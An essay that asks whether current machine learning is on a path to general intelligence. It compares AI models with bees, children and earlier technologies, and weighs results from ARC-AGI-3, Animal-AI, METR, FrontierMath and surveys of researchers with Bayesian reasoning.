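Animal-AI, which Matthew Crosby and colleagues released in 2019, is a virtual arena for giving programs tests like those psychologists give animals. The program sees the arena from the viewpoint of a simple agent, which it can only turn and move forwards or backwards. Green and yellow balls serve as food, and touching a red patch of floor ends the trial.

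In a detour test, the food is behind a transparent wall, so the agent has to turn away from the food to get round the wall. In a hidden-food test, the food is a ball that rolls behind a screen, and the agent has to look for it there. An agent that only heads for food it can see will fail both tests.

Crosby and colleagues held a competition that year. Entrants could build practice arenas out of the same walls, ramps and balls, but the organisers kept the 900 tests secret. The leading entrants trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, and even the best network passed fewer than half the tests. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared them with 30 programs. The programs were about as good as the children at simple navigation but much worse at taking detours and finding hidden food. Both groups did badly at using tools.

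Children are a higher standard than insects, but insects can also remember things they no longer see. The bumblebees in the ball experiment went to where the flower had been. In 2008 Ralph Strauss's group found that if a fruit fly is walking towards a dark stripe, and the stripe vanishes while another briefly draws the fly aside, the fly will often turn back towards where the first stripe was.

In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf, Ben Slater and colleagues let three language models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, steer the Animal-AI agent. The models received snapshots of the arena and replied with short commands to go or turn. They solved some of the easier tests without special training, but the children did better. Those models are now two years old, and newer ones do so much better in other unfamiliar worlds that the result is probably a poor guide to what current models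 can do.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

A program that passes a test may have practised on thousands of similar ones. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, tried to allow for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many skills it already has. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)].

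The top of the fraction is large if the task is very different from anything the system has practised. The bottom is large if the system started with a lot of relevant knowledge or needed a lot of practice. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that do certain jobs. Nobody can calculate these lengths in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

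By this definition, a bee shows little intelligence by flying, an ability it mostly inherits, and more by working out that a ball can serve as a step. A chess program that has played millions of games shows little intelligence by winning the next one.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests based on this idea. As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, the first two versions were static puzzles, while the third, ARC-AGI-3, also requires the player to explore and to find out what the goal is. It consists of 135 small games, each with several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player must also work out what the controls do. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for its own evaluations and another 55 for a competition.

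*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, reduces efficiency to one number, the count of actions a player needs on first meeting a game. If people need h actions to finish a level and a machine needs a, the machine's score for that level is

(h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.

A machine that takes twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. An overall score of 30% is hard to interpret on its own because a machine could get it by playing three games in ten perfectly and failing the rest, or by finishing every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as people.

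At least some people have solved each of the 135 games, though this doesn't show that everyone can solve them all. The human standard, h, has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the release that h was the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players. By September ARC Prize was describing it as the median among players who finished the level, which is easier to match.

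ARC-AGI-3's count doesn't adjust for how much a player has practiced similar games, although Chollet's formula includes that experience in the denominator. The benchmark relies instead on the games being new.

### From half a per cent to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize rescored the models in April, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then led with 0.50%. The next releases scored lower, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

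That software, which engineers call a harness, matters because a language model has no memory between requests. The harness has to send it a record of what has happened so far, and the model has no access to anything the record leaves out. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens the record when it gets too long, a step called compaction.

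ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting when it used its developer's memory features. Without them, its score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, though oddly it did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. With none, it may have put more of its thinking into its notes, which were kept from one move to the next.

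OpenAI had already investigated the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on those games.

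ARC Prize wanted everyone to use the same harness so that it could compare models fairly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said after OpenAI's post that he would not allow software made for the benchmark. He would allow general settings that any customer can use, as long as ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

The 99.9% figure seems fairer for a comparison with animals. A bee keeps its memory of the last few seconds as it moves, and it would do badly in a maze without it. The 62.7% is still useful for comparing models, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

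Astra also learned the games quickly. At its maximum setting with the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

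Some of this efficiency may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format was public, and describes tests on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning made. Opus 5 beat its predecessor by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor at a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on similar games, although his tests can't show what data Anthropic used or whether Astra has the same weakness.

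Newer models have little room to improve on ARC-AGI-3, since a score above 99.9% would hardly show anything new. That applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* was calling the latest frontier model by December 2026.

### Help from outside the model

A harness can also contain solutions that people worked out. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness tailored to that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an entry from the foundation itself, with as much human intelligence as possible built into the harness. That entry scored 95.3% on the public games. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program with memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2%.

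Better general software can apparently make a large difference too. Strands Agents, which makes such software, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness in the company's own test. If the harness contained nothing specific to the games, Opus 5 was capable in July of scoring far above its official 30.16%.

Astra also wrote software when ARC Prize gave it somewhere to run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Astra wrote these tools itself, so they count as part of how it handled the game. But they make the comparison with people uneven, because the human testers had neither a computer nor a notepad.

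An insect has to solve problems with its own nervous system. ARC Prize's competition comes closest to setting machines a similar restriction, because a system has to play without an internet connection, on a single graphics chip, in nine hours. More than 4,900 teams entered in 2026. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, an announcement by the runners-up, the top two teams finished 1.4 percentage points apart and the third was nearly 12 points further back.

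*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning for success in these games. The machine may receive the grid as thousands of numbers, while a person sees shapes at once. But Opus 4.6 perceived its game well enough to score 97.1% once someone gave it a strategy, so perception was not what held it back there. A small system on one chip may have more trouble perceiving the game than a leading model.

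### Long games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are short, whereas Nintendo's Pokémon games take people dozens of hours and require them to remember where things are, train a team of creatures and keep several aims in mind. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with a great deal of help. An independent developer's harness read information from the game's memory and turned it into a map of where the player could walk, and separate copies of the model planned routes and solved boulder puzzles. The first complete run took more than 800 hours, and the developer improved the harness during it.

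GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that, according to OpenAI, gave it only images of the game. Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 did the same from screenshots. So models now need much less help to see and navigate. However, people have written a great many guides to these games, and the internet text used to train a model will include many of them.

The card game Slay the Spire 2 came out after the cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol's training data. The model used Codex, OpenAI's software for programming and using a computer, to beat one of the game's randomly assembled daily challenges. It could still draw on what people had written about the first Slay the Spire, much as a bee that knows one kind of flower can learn another more easily. OpenAI chose which successes to report, so they don't show how often the model fails.

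NetHack resembles an insect's life more closely in that the game generates a new dungeon each time and a character that dies stays dead. In a 2021 competition, programs with hand-written rules beat those that had learned by reinforcement learning, and none came close to finishing the game. The language models of 2024 also did badly. The best of them got less than 2% of the way through NetHack in BALROG, a set of game tests. Those models had trouble with long games in general, so newer models may get further.

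### Why a trained model stops learning

When engineers release a model, they normally stop adjusting its weights, so every later conversation uses the same ones. They do this because millions of people use the same model, and a change that helps one person might harm another. The company would also have to keep testing a model that was always changing.

A deeper reason is that training a network on a new task can make it forget an old one. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for inputs x₁ and x₂. It has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), with both weights at 1. An engineer now trains it to output 3 for (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, training changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The network now gets the new task right but outputs 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would be right for both tasks, but the new task alone provides no signal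 to lower w₂.

Large networks, too, forget because many skills share the same weights. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a network they had taught to add one to other digits. When they then taught it to add two, it soon lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can reduce it by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but this requires storing and reusing old data. They can also make it harder to change the weights that matter most for old skills, but this limits what the network can learn next.

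Networks that keep training can also lose the ability to learn new things. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. In one series, accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. Their remedy, called continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few little-used units with fresh ones.

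Sutton now says that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with him and Khurram Javed. But a method that keeps a network able to learn won't necessarily preserve its old skills, which is a different problem. Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, aims to build a network with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

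Sutton and Javed argue that a mind must keep learning because the world is far more complicated than any mind in it. A mind can only hold a rough approximation of the world, and the best approximation depends on where the mind is. A bee's small brain, for example, can't store every meadow, but it can learn the one around its hive.

The hosts objected that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator when it differs from the road, and that a system able to learn from its own experience could make those corrections itself. The objection still partly holds, because companies can pay engineers to correct simulators for important tasks. Doing so for everything a general intelligence might encounter would be much harder.

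Another way to use experience is to train a model on notes it has written. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model rewrite a passage as study material and then trained it on the result. After practice at writing such material, the model correctly answered 47% of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passages alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

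### What notes can replace

Models can also improve without any change to their weights, because what they read affects what they do. A model that reads "the red door is locked" on one turn may look for a key on the next. If the software stores this as a note, the model can use it again tomorrow. When one of the Sequoia hosts mentioned that assistants already remember things about her, Sutton objected that their weights never change.

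Agno, a company that makes agent software, tested how notes from earlier runs affect a model's play. Without notes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and took 9,422 actions. It then played three more runs with access to notes. Two scored 100%, and the last of these took 7,189 actions, about a quarter fewer than the first run. The other scored 94.81%, slightly below the run without notes. Google's smaller Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 88.78% and 96.42% when given GPT-5.6's notes.

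A bee can't pass its memories to another bee this way, though nestmates do learn from one another. The experiment is also less impressive as a test of learning than of memory, because the notes were about the same games, and a player with a good guide should do well. Testing whether notes from 25 games helped with a 26th would be more informative.

Notes grow until the model can't read them all at once, and then a person or a program has to decide what to leave out. Notes also suit knowledge that can be put into words. A model could write down where the nectar is, but a robot learning to land on a swaying flower has to learn thousands of small adjustments that no one knows how to describe. Learning that kind of skill probably requires changing the weights.

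### Are frozen skills general intelligence?

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", argues that a large set of skills is no substitute for learning quickly. Its main example is AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. After imitating human games, AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice. By that comparison, people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast.

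The post also points out that human skill includes the ability to adapt. A professional who loses to a strange strategy will find an answer after a few more games, while AlphaStar's weights stay the same. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the best humans played it repeatedly and learned to beat it. The post therefore suggests that the machine has the advantage in a five-game match, but that the human would have it over a hundred games in a month.

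The figure of 2,500 is a poor guide to how fast current models learn in use. AlphaStar dates from 2019 and learned StarCraft by changing its weights, while Astra worked out new games within a few levels and needed about half as many actions as people. That count, like the comparison between the bee and the image classifier, leaves out what each side had learned beforehand. The post also claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

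The argument about a month of matches is harder to answer. An opponent who adapts will keep producing situations that the machine's training didn't cover, and the machine has to remember what worked. Notes might be enough, since they helped GPT-5.6 Sol in its later runs on ARC-AGI-3, but the rules of those games don't change to counter the player. Predators and prey do adapt to each other, though mostly over generations.

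Whether frozen weights rule out general intelligence depends on what the rest of the system can learn. If a model with fixed weights and good notes can take up any unfamiliar task and keep improving at it, it would be pedantic to deny that it learns. Current systems can do this for some tasks on a screen. They have not shown that they can do it for skills that are hard to describe, and the weakness on unfamiliar combinations in Ning's tests is a reason not to assume that the ability extends to everything else. These limits are a better reason to doubt that scaling is enough for general intelligence than to doubt that current methods with some additions would be.

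### What the games leave untested

ARC Prize says that its games have fixed mechanics and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The games also don't change until the player moves, so a model can think for minutes about one move. A fly has a fraction of a second to escape a swatter.

Mistakes are also less serious in these tests than they are for an insect, because nothing in them can damage the machine that runs the model. *ARC-AGI-3* treats death, lost progress and wasted energy as risks reflected in its count of actions. That is reasonable in a game, where a player who dies has only used up some moves and can try again. Even in NetHack, where death is permanent, the same program can start again with a new character. A bee that flies into a web can't try again, so it can't find out everything by experiment.

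A young bumblebee queen also has to keep herself alive for months. She spends the winter alone underground, finds a nest site in spring and raises her first workers without help, living on stored fat and whatever nectar she can find. No game result shows whether a machine could look after a body for that long with nobody to recharge it, repair it or restart its program.

Most insects also fail at this, dying before they can reproduce, and the species survives because there are so many of them. A fair test would therefore release a large number of machines and count how many were still working at the end of the season. The machines would pass if about as many of them survived as insects do.

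## Whether lacking general intelligence today is a fair test of progress

No machine could yet live through a bumblebee queen's year, and by most accounts no machine has fully general intelligence either. People who make the missing-insect objection count this against current methods. The reply is that they are testing too early, because a technology doesn't reach its goal until late in its development. We should therefore expect general intelligence to be missing today even if the research is going well.

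Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. By 1750 no steam engine had pulled a train, and the first steam locomotive to run on rails was still 54 years away. Alchemists had not turned lead into gold by 1750 either, and never would. Anyone who judged steam engineering and alchemy only by whether they had reached these goals would have rated them the same.

### How much a missing insect should count

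Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It compares how probable the evidence is if the belief is true with how probable it is if the belief is false:

P(path | no insect) = P(path) × P(no insect | path) ÷ [P(path) × P(no insect | path) + P(no path) × P(no insect | no path)]

The upright bar means "given", and "no insect" means that nobody has yet built a machine that matches a whole insect.

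Suppose you start from even odds. If current methods lead nowhere, there is perhaps a 95% chance that nobody would have built a machine insect by now. (The other 5% allows for engineers who build one with methods that go no further.) If current methods are on a path, suppose the chance is 70%. Then your belief in the path should become

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%.

That is a small change from 50%. But if a real path would very probably have produced a machine insect by now, so that the chance of not having one is only 20%, the answer is

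(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

The 95% figure has little effect on the answer. Replacing it with 85% or 100% in the 70% case changes the answer to 45% or 41%, respectively. Nearly all of the dispute is about how likely we would be to lack a machine insect if current methods were on a path to general intelligence.

That chance also depends on the specific claim about the path. If the claim is that scaling is enough, more computing and data should have improved the control of bodies along with everything else, so the lack of a machine insect is more surprising. With the chance at 50%, belief in that claim falls from even odds to 34%. If the claim is only that current systems will speed up research, there is little reason to expect a machine insect first. With the chance at 90%, belief in that claim falls only from even odds to 49%.

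The absence of general intelligence today is even weaker evidence that current methods lead nowhere. That absence is certain if they lead nowhere, but perhaps 95% likely this early even if they are on a path to general intelligence, so it should lower your confidence that they are on a path from 50% to only 49%. It will become stronger evidence if it lasts. Someone who starts at 50% and thinks methods on a real path have an 80% chance of reaching general intelligence by 2040 should drop to 17% if it hasn't arrived by then.

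### Who would build an insect

Even if machine learning is on a path to general intelligence, we should not expect it to have produced a machine insect, mainly because hardly anyone is paid to make one. A farmer can buy about 10,000 live honeybees for roughly 200 dollars, or two cents each, and they find their own food. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks a direct model of even a honeybee's brain may well come after general intelligence because there is so little economic incentive to build one. AI companies have put most of their money into text and programming, which had customers and plenty of training data, so the order in which machines acquire abilities partly reflects commercial demand.

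Cannell's remark is about copying a bee's brain, whereas the missing-insect objection only requires a machine that behaves as well as a bee. An engineer could try to build such a machine without copying the brain, but would still have trouble finding funding.

On the other hand, insect intelligence looks like an easier case of general intelligence, which includes coping with unfamiliar situations. A bee does a modest amount of this with a million neurons. If current methods can eventually produce the human version, the bee's version should be fairly easy to produce, much as a student who can do calculus can usually do long division. The comparison is imperfect because students learn long division first, while language models did not go through an insect-like stage.

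Robotics is also well funded. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has paid for tiny flying robots since the 1990s. Buyers would pay for much of what an insect does, such as working for weeks without help, getting up after a fall and learning its way around a new place. A lack of incentive explains why nobody has built a machine that gathers nectar and mates, but it doesn't explain why a household robot still needs somebody nearby to rescue it. Batteries and motors account for some of the remaining gap between robots and insects, and we can learn little about machine learning from that part.

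The excuse about incentives doesn't apply to self-driving cars, an example used by Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul that nobody has built a level-5 self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person can, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, puts the teenager's practice at up to 100 hours. By then, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had logged millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow.

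Companies have spent many billions of dollars on self-driving cars, so their failure to reach level 5 is better evidence than the lack of an artificial insect that machine learning is not on a path to general intelligence. But it is mainly evidence about sample efficiency, and even there, comparing the cars with a teenager learning to drive is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move.

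Driving also shows how quickly a claim that machines can't yet do something can go out of date. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists failed forecasts, including 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 and Elon Musk's promise in 2019 of a million within a year. But by the spring of 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in driverless cars. The forecasts were much too early, but anyone who concluded in 2020 that driverless taxis were a dead end was also wrong.

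The claim that current methods need some additions seems closer to 70% likely than to 20%. Few people have tried to build a whole insect, and those who tried to build parts of one have made progress. Someone who thinks coping with an open-ended world is a single ability, which a method either produces or doesn't, could reasonably choose a much lower probability.

### The monkey and the moon

Evidence of progress has to meet the same standard. We can't use a result, however impressive, to judge whether current methods are on a path to general intelligence if we would see that result either way.

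The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, thought that AI researchers had always ignored this. He called their mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that the first programs were already on a continuum that ends in AI, so that any improvement is progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

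Mitchell thinks people still reason this way. When a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, she writes, people often assume the whole field is that much further along. Admirers described the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its quiz-playing program Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and others described GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence.

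A monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon would get higher whether or not trees led there, so its height isn't evidence that the route works. But the analogy doesn't show that AI research is like climbing a tree. We can see that trees stop well short of the moon, but nobody knows where current methods will stop, so Dreyfus had to argue that they wouldn't get past the problem of common sense.

Critics who named a specific obstacle have sometimes been wrong. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against people, including all its matches against beginners. Papert was right about the arm, but it took more than half a century, so the result does little to vindicate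 the optimists of 1968.

Sarah Constantin, a more careful sceptic, collected scores in chess, Go, arcade games, image and speech recognition, translation and language tasks in *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017). Neural networks had brought sudden jumps in image and speech recognition. In strategy games and language, she found no clear sign that they did better than the existing trend. In Go, exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in playing strength.

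She concluded that nothing in this record suggested that the algorithms of the time would soon lead to general AI. She also quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who said that the field had found general approaches to building narrow systems, which need not lead to general approaches to building general ones. She most wanted to see a trend in how well systems transferred skills between domains, but she couldn't find any estimates of one.

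Constantin later corrected her claim that progress in image recognition was slowing down. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten as it gets close. Improving from 90% to 99% cuts errors by a factor of ten, and so does improving from 99% to 99.9%, but the second improvement looks much smaller on a chart of accuracy. When she used the logarithm of the error rate instead, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady, apart from a jump in 2012 when neural networks arrived.

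Her conclusion was reasonable in January 2017. But within about three years, language models could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. This was the kind of evidence she had looked for. It came from scaling up networks that predict text, and language was one of the areas where neural networks had impressed her least.

### The record since 2025

The best-known trend now comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives models tasks, most of them in programming, and measures how long skilled people need for the same tasks. It then fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

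chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring.

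According to METR's January figures, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only every 196 days since 2019. At the faster rate it grows 17-fold in a year, and at the slower rate less than fourfold. Later estimates by other groups fall in between, with a doubling time of about four months.

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't say whether the trend has continued since the spring. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Succeeding half the time is also not enough for most jobs. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* adds that a benchmark only marks an answer right or wrong. Code can pass every test and still be bloated or duplicate other parts of the program, which makes later work harder.

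The same post points out that it is strange for the trend to exist at all, because a task doesn't get harder just by getting longer. A robot that could assemble ten bookshelves could presumably assemble twenty. The post suggests that long projects may need more high-level skills, such as dividing the work into parts that will fit together. If that is right, a longer horizon is evidence of new abilities as well as more stamina. Practice on long projects is also slow, because a model learns little more from each attempt than whether it succeeded, even if the attempt took a month.

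AI has improved even faster at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems from Epoch, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score when Tier 4 came out in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

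Programming tests have had similar trouble. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that companies had used for years to compare models. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. These faults lowered models' scores, since even a perfect programmer might have failed about 82 problems, a sixth of the whole set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores.

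Mitchell had warned that the names of benchmarks also mislead. Researchers name a benchmark after the ability they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension" or "general language understanding", and when a machine beats the human score, newspapers report that it reads better than people. But the machine may have found a shortcut, such as a word that tends to appear in right answers. Biologists have the same problem with bees that seem to understand "above" and "below".

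These faults make individual scores doubtful, but they do not easily account for the whole record. Someone who thought in 2025 that language models only repeated what they had read would not have expected a model to solve nearly all of a set of unpublished research-level problems 14 months later.

LeCun can reply that this does not surprise him. He told the audience in Seoul that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, and that most of the real world is much harder to predict. On that view, programming and mathematics have seen the steepest progress but provide the least evidence about general intelligence. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1% to 99.9% fits this explanation less well, since a player has to work out the rules of each game by acting in it.

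Bayes' rule can combine these results with the absence of a machine insect. Suppose that absence has lowered someone's probability that machine learning is on a path to general intelligence from 50% to 42%. If they think the record since 2025 was five times as likely if machine learning is on such a path as if it isn't, they should raise their probability to 79%. If they agree with LeCun and think the record was only one and a half times as likely, they should raise it to about 52%. So even fairly weak evidence of progress offsets the absence of a machine insect, provided that a path to general intelligence would probably not have produced a machine insect by now.

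### Who holds which view

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report. According to Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 53% of respondents were from North America and 67% were academics, so people at the companies that build the largest models made up a small share of them. Respondents also answered before most of the progress described above.

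LeCun is the best-known member of that majority. In an interview that Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* describes, he said that we will not reach human-level AI just by scaling language models. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* sets out the calculation he likes to use. A large language model trains on up to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of about 3 bytes each:

3 × 10^13 tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10^13 bytes.

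A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes = 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

So the child has taken in at least as much data through its eyes as the model has from almost all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that text alone can't be enough.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the amounts, even if they are right. Most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what it saw a moment earlier, while text is far more compressed. Children born blind also grow up as intelligent as anyone else, without any of this visual data. The calculation does show that plenty of data exists outside text, which is useful to anyone who expects the supply of text to run out.

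Both proponents and critics of neural networks have said that current methods need additions. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in August 2025 that we will have general intelligence when AI systems can learn continuously. The post's author agrees that something is missing but does not know what. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised neural networks for decades, wrote in 2018 that other techniques would have to supplement them, and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was generally intelligent. Altman and Marcus disagree about how much is missing.

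AAAI (2025) comes close to this view in its chapter on embodied AI. According to the chapter, nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks, and there has been no intrinsic obstacle so far. The chapter also says that a system can't learn to act by passively reading text or watching video, which is a reason to expect that the missing blocks involve acting in the world.

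LeCun rejects language models as a path to human-like intelligence, but he is pursuing another kind of machine learning that he thinks could lead there. In Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he calls language models "not a viable path" (in French) and proposes an architecture called JEPA instead. One network turns what a camera sees into a list of numbers, and another predicts the list for a later moment. The system can therefore predict that a ball will fall without predicting how every leaf behind it will move. JEPA would replace the language model, but it is still a neural network that learns from data by making predictions. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun left Meta after 12 years and raised about a billion dollars for a company to build such systems.

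Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects general intelligence to come from a new approach that resembles how the brain's cortex learns and is further from current methods than LeCun's. He doubts that engineers can reach general intelligence by adding brain-like parts to a language model, because they already use most of the parts that would help.

The leaders of AI laboratories increasingly talk about the third claim, that current systems will speed up the research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to CafeF, Meta's AI chief said in late 2026 that superintelligence was a little more than a year away. All of them, like LeCun, need investors to believe that their products will improve.

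Forecasters who don't run AI laboratories have been more cautious about this claim. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of programming three to five years later than an earlier version had, largely because its creators expected less speed-up from AI before that point. They have since revised their forecasts again.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks the real test is whether a system can come up with new ideas, and he thinks language models don't. If he's right, that limits how much they could help with research that depends on new ideas. The proof that OpenAI credits to GPT-5.6 Sol would be evidence against him if its key ideas were new.

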